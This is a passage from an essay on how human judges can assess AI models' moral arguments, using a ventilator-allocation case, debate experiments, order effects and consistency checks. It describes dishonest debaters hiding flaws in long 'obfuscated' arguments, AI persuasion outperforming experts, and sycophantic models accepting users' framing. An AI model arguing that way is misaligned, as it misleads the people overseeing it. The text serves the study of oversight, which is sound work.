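People are more likely to have strong feelings about who should get a ventilator than about the plot of an old science-fiction story, so more recent experiments have looked at judges' existing beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* recruited people with different views on COVID-19 and found that debate helped them assess controversial claims.

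For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to answer questions about ten little-known developments in science and technology. They arranged the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, tends to misjudge a claim about how the United States regulated them. Judges' accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and fell from 51 to 49 percent in the consultancy condition.

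This supports hearing both sides, but only weakly. The debate group happened to start lower, so it had more room to improve. The two groups finished nine points apart, which could easily be chance with roughly a hundred people or fewer in each, and 58 percent is not far above guessing.

Checking the facts may not correct a judge's false impression. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then research it online for about 20 minutes. The research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Their final accuracy was 73 to 74 percent, about the same as the model's 75 percent and the 73 percent of ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer.

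Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias. When people found support for one claim in an answer, they may have become more confident in the whole answer. A judge could make the same mistake with the ventilator argument. After looking up the life expectancies and finding them accurate, the judge may feel surer that years of life should decide the matter, even though accurate life expectancies are not evidence for that.

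These newer experiments still concern facts, but they also show that the assessment has to include the judge's starting belief, which more time and research don't necessarily correct.

### Arguments too long to check

Even an unbiased judge can lose track of an argument with many steps. An *obfuscated argument* has a flaw that neither the judge nor the opposing debater can find.

An example from number theory shows how this can happen. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can prove that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and argues that it has no factor between 1 and some number X, and none between X and RSA-2048. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but can't say which without learning something about factors that nobody can find. The honest debater can only say that there must be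 an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

The problem also came up in practice debates about physics. The dishonest side could break a false answer into plausible parts and keep breaking those down. A judge who checked a few steps would probably find nothing wrong. Honest arguments can also be long and complicated, so the judge couldn't identify the dishonest one by length alone.

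Here is a moral argument of this kind, built from the ventilator case:

1. A year of life matters as much to one person as to another.
2. The patient who would lose more years therefore faces the greater loss.
3. A hospital that can prevent only one of two losses should prevent the greater.
4. Which patient arrived first is a matter of luck.
5. Luck shouldn't decide who lives.
6. A patient already on a ventilator therefore has no special claim to it.
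7. Switching off a ventilator doesn't kill a patient; it lets the illness take its course.
8. A patient who will almost certainly arrive tomorrow counts as much as one who is here today.

The conclusion is that the hospital should take a 65-year-old off the ventilator tonight so that it is free for a 35-year-old expected in the morning. Most people will reject that, but they will blame different steps, such as 3, 7 or 8, and a model could write a decent defence of whichever step the judge picks.

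Small doubts add up in a chain like this. If a judge is 90 percent sure of each of the eight steps, and the doubts are independent, the judge should be only 43 percent sure that all eight are true (0.9^8). This is easy to miss when reading the steps one at a time, because each seems safe enough.

A judge can put more trust in an argument that is short enough to check at every step, or in one with enough separate support to survive a few mistakes. The ventilator verdict would have such support if the model had also argued for it from fair innings. So the judge can ask for the shortest version of the argument, and ask which steps the conclusion doesn't depend on.

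The judge can also check a long argument at its midpoint, by asking whether step 6 seems right by itself when the younger patient is already in the building. If it does, and the final conclusion still seems wrong, the error is probably in step 7, step 8, or the inference from them to the conclusion. This doesn't help with the RSA-2048 argument, because nobody can tell which half of it is false. In ethics, the method is only as reliable as the judge's verdict on the midpoint.

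### How steady the judge's verdicts are

A test case counts against a principle only if the judge's verdict on the case is reliable. Judges tend to assume it is, but moral verdicts can depend on something as trivial as the order in which the cases are presented.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The scenarios concerned whether harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, and whether bad luck can make an act worse. The order changed people's verdicts, and it affected philosophers about as much as everyone else.

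The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. A judge cross-examining an AI who hears the case of two patients against one before the case of the ill 30-year-old might therefore accept a principle that they would have rejected if they had heard the cases in the opposite order.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman again found that philosophers were as susceptible as other academics to the order in which cases were presented, and to whether a choice was described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or that they already had a stable view on it, were no less susceptible.

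People can also lose track of what their view was. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had 160 people fill in a paper survey of moral opinions. A concealed strip of paper then changed some of the statements, so that people's answers expressed the opposite opinion. When the researchers asked people to explain their answers, 69 percent missed at least one of two reversals. Many argued coherently for the position they had just rejected.

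Wang and Koch did something similar to models by telling them they had given a different answer earlier. It could also happen to a judge in a long conversation. If the model writes "since you agree that years matter most", a judge who never said so may not object, and may even start defending that view.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

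A model with a good argument ought to persuade, but a judge with only one adviser can also be persuaded of something false. Khan and colleagues made advisers more persuasive by having them write several drafts and picking the one that a model predicted would be most convincing. As the advisers became more persuasive, the judge's accuracy fell. In debates, the same method made the judge more accurate. The judge in these comparisons was a model, so the size of the effect on people is unknown. Still, if a judge feels convinced after an hour alone with a model, that feeling is weaker evidence that the model is right than the judge might think.

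### Precautions for the judge

None of these weaknesses has a complete remedy, but some precautions do have evidence from factual questions or from experiments on order:

| Weakness | Precaution | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting towards the model's view, or forgetting one's own | Seal a verdict before reading the argument | Partly |
| Relying on one adviser | Read an argument for each side before asking questions | Yes, with mixed results |
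| Stopping too soon | Ask at least one more question after changing one's mind | No |
| A flaw hidden in a long argument | Ask for a shorter version and test the halfway point | Not on moral arguments |
| Order effects | Draw the order of the test cases by lot | Not as a remedy for a single judge |
| One person's bias or inattention | Have a second judge decide independently | Yes, and voting helped |
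| Being carried along by a persuasive argument | Wait before deciding | A short delay didn't reduce order effects |

The evidence for recording a verdict before seeing the AI's argument is indirect. Bowman and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that people working with an AI system did worse when they saw its answer and reasons before trying the problem themselves. This supports making up one's mind first, but it doesn't show that writing the verdict down protects a judge from being misled afterwards. Recchia and colleagues recorded a first answer from every participant, and many still moved towards the model's mistakes. Carro and colleagues also recorded first answers from everyone, so neither experiment can show what difference recording them made.

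In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the people saw the model's arguments for each of the two answers before they began asking questions. This didn't improve overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and it made their stated probabilities slightly less accurate. But they were right more often on the questions that the model got wrong, which is when a judge most needs help. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. The ventilator judge could try reading arguments for both sides with only a fresh session or two.

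The advice about stopping comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In a third of the mistaken verdicts after human debates, the judge had ended the session after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's latest reasoning. This problem was less common with a single adviser. The paper suggests requiring another round when a judge tries to stop at either of those points, but it didn't test this.

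Drawing the order of the cases by lot prevents the judge or the model from choosing an order that happens to suit one side, but the order can still affect the judge's verdicts. Two judges can do better by taking the cases in opposite orders and comparing their verdicts. If they agree on the case of the ill 30-year-old but differ on the case of two patients against one, they should give the latter less weight until they have worked out why they differ.

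The second judge should reach a verdict before talking to the first. When Carro and colleagues combined the independent votes of several people who had read a debate, accuracy rose from 43 percent before the debate to 63 percent after it. When they gave more weight to confident votes, it rose from 46 to 65 percent. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63 percent before the discussion and 62 percent after it. When two careful judges disagree on a moral question, each has reason to be less sure.

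A model may not be a good substitute for the second person. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised accuracy for some AI judges and lowered it for others. Panels of copies of one model also tended to follow the majority. A copy that was the only one with the right answer gave it up in 26 percent of cases, while a copy that was the only one with the wrong answer corrected it in only 18 percent.

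The evidence for waiting, the most natural precaution, is discouraging. In their 2015 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to think about other versions of the scenario. Order and wording affected these participants' judgments as much as the other participants'. The pause was brief and took place during a survey, so a night away from a persuasive model may work differently. A judge who waits should write down a fresh verdict the next day before rereading the conversation, since rereading exposes them to the persuasive text again.

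## What consistent and inconsistent answers show about correctness

Suppose the judge has taken these precautions and caught the model in the contradiction about disability. The model said that a disability should never count against a patient, but under row 6 of the record, a patient can be passed over because her disability will shorten her life.

A contradiction shows that at least one of the statements behind it is false, but not which one. This contradiction therefore doesn't prove row 6 false, because the false statement could just as well be the model's claim about disability.

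Socrates shows only that a definition of courage and the other premises can't all be true, as Potter explains in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth*, but he talks as if he had refuted the definition. Gregory Vlastos called this the problem of the elenchus.

Vlastos's own solution, which *Socratic philosophizing* also discusses, was that Socrates relied on further assumptions, chiefly that anyone who holds a false moral belief also holds true beliefs that contradict it. A patient questioner could then always find a true belief to set against the false one, and anyone who stayed consistent through enough questioning would have only true beliefs left. Donald Davidson, writing in the London Review of Books (*Plato’s Philosopher*), thought that Plato himself returned to the hope of reaching truth through consistency. It's hard to see why Socrates's assumption would hold for a language model,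 which may have learned a mistaken view along with everything that fits it.

To decide which statement to reject, the judge has to rely on how confident they were in each before seeing the contradiction. Suppose the judge was 60 percent sure of row 6 and 90 percent sure of the claim about disability, and treated the two as independent. The probability that both were true was 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which the contradiction rules out. Of the remaining 0.46, row 6 alone is true in 0.06 and the disability claim alone in 0.36. The judge should now be 13 percent sure of row 6 (0.06/0.46) and 78 percent sure of the disability claim (0.36/0.46). A judge who started with the two figures reversed would reject the disability claim after the same answers.

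### How many answers must be wrong

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this logic into a general scheme for testing AI systems. The tester needs a relation P between questions and a relation Q between answers, such that whenever P holds between the questions, Q must hold between the right answers:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

The x's are questions and the y's are the right answers, which the tester doesn't know. If P holds but the model's answers violate Q, at least one of those answers is wrong. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50 percent chance of getting past the group stage. For the ventilator, P could be that the two questions are whether the hospital should give the machine to one patient and whether it should give the same machine to the other.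 Q could be that the right answers aren't both yes.

The scheme assumes that a right answer exists even though nobody knows it. This assumption is safe in chess, where every position has a definite result under perfect play, but philosophers dispute it in ethics. If there is no right answer about the ventilator, a model that says yes to both patients has still given the hospital useless advice, but the tester can't conclude that one of the answers is wrong.

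Chess also shows that a system can contradict itself and still be very good. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human and rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring a position doesn't change the game. But the program's rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent. In one position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning, which fell to 0 after the move it recommended.

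The number of contradictions found depends partly on how hard someone looks. A search algorithm that picked positions likely to make the program contradict itself found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling did. So a judge who finds no contradiction in three easy pairs of questions has learned very little.

Contradictions limit how many answers can be wrong, but only within a wide range. Suppose a hospital asks a model 100 pairs of yes/no questions, where both questions in a pair mean the same thing, and the model contradicts itself on 20 pairs. Each of those 20 pairs contains exactly one wrong answer. In each of the other 80 pairs, the answers are both right or both wrong, so those pairs contain between 0 and 160 wrong answers. In total, between 20 and 180 of the 200 answers are wrong, or 10 to 90 percent.

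If the model never contradicts itself, anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of its answers could be wrong. In general, if a share d of the pairs are contradictory, the share of wrong answers is between d/2 and 1 − d/2. Greater consistency therefore widens the range, because only a consistent model can be right every time or wrong every time. If "draw lots" is a third possible answer, both answers in a contradictory pair can be wrong, so the upper limit rises to 100 percent.

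Even the strong assumption that mistakes are random narrows the range only to two widely separated values. If each answer is right with probability a, independently of the others, two answers differ with probability 2a(1 − a). This equals 20 percent when a is about 0.89 or about 0.11, so the model could be right nearly nine times in ten or wrong nearly nine times in ten. The assumption is also unrealistic, because a model with a mistaken principle will tend to make the same mistake on both questions.

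### Consistent positions that are wrong

The British philosopher R. M. Hare held that people who make a moral judgment must be willing to apply it to everyone, including themselves in the other person's place. Most people who defend a cruel principle back down when asked to do this. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare described a *fanatic* who doesn't, a Nazi who wants Jews killed and sincerely accepts that he should be killed too if he turns out to be Jewish. His position is monstrous but consistent. Hare thought such people were rare, and later argued that someone who fully understood what the victims would suffer could hardly remain a fanatic, but that understanding requires more than consistency.

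A model could pass the reversed-roles test in the same way. If it always gives the ventilator to the younger patient, even if the difference is a single day, its answers won't contradict each other when the patients swap places.

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain much as anyone does, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Sharon Street defends a version of this man, and the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies to her. According to the post, Street notes that if the man's preferences change when Tuesday arrives, his earlier and later selves effectively work against each other. But she also considers people without this conflict, whom she calls *ideally coherent eccentrics*. They have bizarre values, follow them perfectly and get no facts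 wrong. One is a coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whose highest aim is to make others suffer.

Street is a *constructivist*. She thinks that what people have reason to do depends on what they value, so she doesn't conclude that these eccentrics are mistaken. On her view, a fully coherent Caligula has no reason to stop. A moral *realist* thinks moral truths hold whatever anyone values, and can say that even a fully coherent Caligula is wrong. A constructivist will therefore give consistency more weight than a realist will. But a hospital that accepted constructivism would presumably still care about the values of its patients, its staff and the public, and a model can be perfectly coherent without sharing them.

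Philosophers of knowledge face the same difficulty with beliefs in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* calls it the alternative systems objection, which says that for any coherent set of beliefs, another set could be just as coherent but incompatible with it. A model could answer consistently by always saving the most years of life, always saving the most lives or always treating the youngest first, but these rules can give the ventilator to different patients.

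### The case for coherence

Most moral philosophers nevertheless try to make their views coherent, using a method John Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. They start from considered judgments, which people make when they are calm and well informed and have nothing to gain. The philosophers then look for principles that would explain these judgments, and where a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise one or the other until everything fits.

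The *narrow* version adjusts principles to fit the initial judgments and changes those judgments only slightly. Rawls and Norman Daniels defended a *wide* version, which also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, such as theories of what a person is. Cross-examination includes some of the same steps. A test case checks a principle against a judgment, and a strong objection introduces a rival principle. A position that has survived many of these tests has had many chances to fail, which is a reason to take it more seriously than a first impression.

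Daniels added the condition that the background theories must draw on different judgments from those that support the principle. Suppose the model defends row 6 by saying that hospitals exist to produce as much life as possible, then defends that theory by saying that the younger patient should obviously get the ventilator. The theory then adds no support. To check for this, the judge can ask the model to defend the theory without mentioning choices between patients.

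Richard Brandt objected to reflective equilibrium in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that "initial credence levels, for a person, correspond to credibilities". In other words, someone can feel sure of a judgment that deserves no trust, and making a set of such judgments consistent would only produce a coherent fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* reports an example from Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, in which someone's considered judgment is that morality requires killing people at random. The standard method has no rule that excludes this judgment at the start.

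T. M. Scanlon replies that justification comes more from examining and revising judgments than from the judgments one starts with. Baumberger and Brun instead require enough of the final commitments to have some credibility apart from their coherence. Their reply seems safer because it accepts Brandt's point and identifies what is missing. A model's starting judgments come from its training text and from further training that partly rewards answers people like. Much of that text records careful human thought, so these judgments have some value, but their credibility needs a separate argument.

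Different people can reach different reflective equilibria. Scanlon advises finding where they diverged and asking who made the better decision there. If one model argues coherently for saving the most years of life and another for drawing lots, the judge can look for the first commitment on which their records differ.

### When agreement makes a claim more probable

In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis compared coherent beliefs to witnesses who agree. If several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it very probable, because they would be unlikely to hit on the same false story by chance. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, examines two conditions for this. The witnesses must be independent, meaning roughly that each report depends only on the fact it reports, and each witness must be at least slightly reliable alone.

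Suppose a claim is 50 percent likely to be true, and five independent witnesses, each right 60 percent of the time, support it. Each report multiplies the odds, which start at 1 to 1, by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so five reports raise them to about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88 percent. If four of the witnesses copied the first, the five reports count as one and the probability is only 60 percent. If each witness is right only half the time, each report multiplies the odds by 1, so the probability stays at 50 percent however many agree.

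Laurence BonJour had claimed that agreement between independent witnesses could create credibility even if no report had any alone. Olsson, generalising a proof by Michael Huemer, showed that this is impossible on the standard definition of independence. (Huemer has since come to doubt that definition.)

Consistent answers from one model are weak evidence that its moral argument is correct, because the answers aren't independent. Its answers in five fresh sessions all come from the same training, so they are more like copied testimony than five separate reports. The rows of the commitment record are even less independent, since the model gave its principle to support its verdict. Olsson points out that a well-written novel can be more coherent than reality and still not be true. Agreement between models from different companies would be somewhat better evidence, though these models learn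 from much of the same text.

Even with independent and partly reliable sources, the more coherent of two stories isn't always the more probable. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove this with two sets of three claims. The table gives the chances before anyone has reported anything, and then the chance that all three claims are true after three sources have reported them:

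| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| All three true, after reports from good sources | 61% | 65% |
| All three true, after reports from weak sources | 17% | 15% |

In this example, a good source reports a false claim one tenth as often as a true one, and a weak source half as often. The final figures come from multiplying each starting chance by that fraction once for every false claim, then dividing each result by their total. For set A with good sources, the chance that every claim is true is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.001), or 61 percent.

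Set B is more probable than set A if the sources are good, but less probable if they are weak. So whichever set someone calls more coherent, it will be the less probable one at some level of reliability. This result applies to any measure of coherence that depends only on the probabilities of the claims and can rank every pair of sets. Bovens and Hartmann think the assumption that every pair can be ranked is the weakest part of their argument.

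The theorem shows that coherence can mislead, but not that it usually does. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports simulations by Staffan Angere in which, on almost every established measure of coherence, the more coherent set was more probable in most cases. It also notes that incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs. A judge can rely more on inconsistency than on consistency. A contradiction means that something needs revising, but a judge comparing two models can't assume that the more consistent one is right.

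### A model that became steadier but no more accurate

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded the smaller Gemma-4 model for good moral arguments, hoping that a model that argued better would also judge better. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to confirm that each involved two duties that nobody could fulfil together. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism, writing eight arguments for each framework and comparing them in pairs.

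| What the researchers measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with both narrators of the same quarrel | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the framing of the user's question | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

A judge who tested the model only by swapping the order of the options would have thought it much improved. It also sounded more authoritative, using "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often. But it was about as sycophantic as before, and it did slightly worse on the fables.

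The trained model's consistency didn't carry over to another task. When it compared the quality of two arguments, its preference changed with their order in 38.5 percent of pairs, up from 29.9 percent. Consistency can also take little effort to produce. Putting four well-chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt cut the order effect on verdicts to 2.1 percent, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29 percent of cases.

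This is a small model, and the researchers trained each version only once, though two variants of the training gave the same broad pattern. The fables are also a rough stand-in for moral correctness, because each has one official moral, and picking it out is closer to reading comprehension than to deciding who gets a ventilator. The results show that training can more than halve one kind of inconsistency without making the model more accurate on a separate test. They don't show any particular answer becoming both more consistent and more wrong, because the steadier verdicts and the fables came from different tests.

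### How much a passed test is worth

The value of a pass depends on how often a bad model would also pass. Call a model *sound* if its verdicts on cases like this one are right and for the right reasons. Suppose the judge starts out 50 percent confident that the model is sound, and that sound models pass a certain test 95 percent of the time. (They sometimes fail because of run-to-run variation.) If unsound models pass it 40 percent of the time, Bayes's theorem gives the judge's confidence after a pass:

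(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 0.70

If unsound models pass 90 percent of the time, the same calculation gives only about 0.51. The effect of a failure is larger in both cases:

| | Unsound models pass 40% of the time | Unsound models pass 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence after a pass | 70% | 51% |
| Confidence after a failure | 8% | 33% |

These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for moral questions. But some tests probably resemble the right-hand column more than others. Once developers train their models to ignore the order of the options, many unsound models will pass that test, so a pass will be weaker evidence that a model is sound.

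Three passes in the left-hand column raise the judge's confidence to 93 percent if every unsound model has a 40 percent chance of passing each test, regardless of earlier results. But some unsound models may follow a mistaken principle faithfully, and they will pass nearly every test of consistency. Suppose a fifth of unsound models are like this and pass as often as sound ones. More tests eliminate the careless models but leave 50 sound models for every 10 that are consistently mistaken, so the judge's confidence can approach 83 percent (50/60) but never exceed it. To become more confident than that, the judge needs another kind of evidence, such as an argument against the mistaken principle itself.

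### When inconsistency isn't a mistake

A model may also fail a consistency test innocently, because it is unsure. The judge can check whether the model's stated confidence matches its answers without knowing which choice is right. If the model says it is 60 percent confident in choosing the younger patient and does so in six runs out of ten, its answers fit its stated doubt, although it would be more helpful to say in every run that the case is close. If it claims 95 percent confidence and its answers split the same way, it is overstating how settled its view is.

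It can even be reasonable to hold beliefs that can't all be true. In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described an author who believes every sentence in their book but admits in the preface that it must contain some mistakes. If a commitment record has 50 rows, each 98 percent likely to be true and independent of the rest, the chance that all are true is about 36 percent (0.98^50). So a model can reasonably stand by every row while adding that at least one is probably false.

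Reasons may also depend on context. Jonathan Dancy argues that a consideration that favours something in one case can count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Ordinarily, the fact that something looks red is a reason to believe it is red. For someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it's a reason to believe it is blue. Similarly, the fact that a ventilator would extend a patient's life normally counts in favour of using it, but may count against using it if the patient wants to die and is in pain that nobody can relieve. Shelly Kagan gives a similar warning about adding up separate features.

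If Dancy is right, a model can give different verdicts on two similar cases without contradicting itself. But this could excuse any pair of answers, so the judge should ask which difference between the cases changed the force of the reason and test that explanation on a third case. This excuse doesn't work when only the order of the patients' names has changed, since the facts are the same.

Finally, the case may be a dilemma without a single right answer. Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that such dilemmas don't show that a person's principles are inconsistent. She imagined a card game with two rules: black cards beat red ones, and high cards beat low ones. If someone plays a red ace against a black two, the rules give no winner. They are still consistent, because a game could be played without that happening. "Never abandon a patient" and "save as many patients as possible" may conflict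 in the same way when there is only one ventilator.

Feldman and Hazlett's *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution* goes further and argues that ambivalence, defined as unresolved inconsistent desire, is sometimes appropriate. A doctor who wants each of two patients to have the only ventilator could be an example. But the paper is about desires, and a hospital still needs a recommendation. If the model thinks either choice is acceptable, it should say so. It may then choose differently on different days without error, but it can't say on Monday that the younger patient *must* have the ventilator and on Tuesday that the older one must.

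### Reading the answers

The table assumes that the questions really do test consistency, and that the judge has repeated them often enough to rule out chance.

| What the judge observes | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model says that each patient should get the only ventilator | At least one answer is wrong, if there is a right answer | Which one, and whether a right answer exists |
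| 20 of 100 pairs of equivalent yes/no questions get contradictory answers | Between 10 and 90 percent of the answers are wrong | Where in that range the truth lies |
| None of the 100 pairs gets contradictory answers | The model is steady on these questions | Everything from no errors to nothing but errors |
| The same verdict comes back in ten fresh sessions | The model has a stable view | Whether the view is right, since the sessions aren't independent |
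| The stated principle predicts verdicts on new cases that rival rules would decide differently | The model acts as if it follows that principle | Whether the principle is right, and whether it's the model's real reason |
| Two cases that differ in one fact get different verdicts | The model treats that fact as relevant, or is being inconsistent | Which of these it is, until the model has explained and defended the difference |
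| Verdicts split six to four, and the model said the case was close | The model is unsure and says so | Whether the case really is close |
| The argument survives an objection that has defeated similar arguments | Some added confidence in the argument | How much, since nobody knows how often bad arguments survive |
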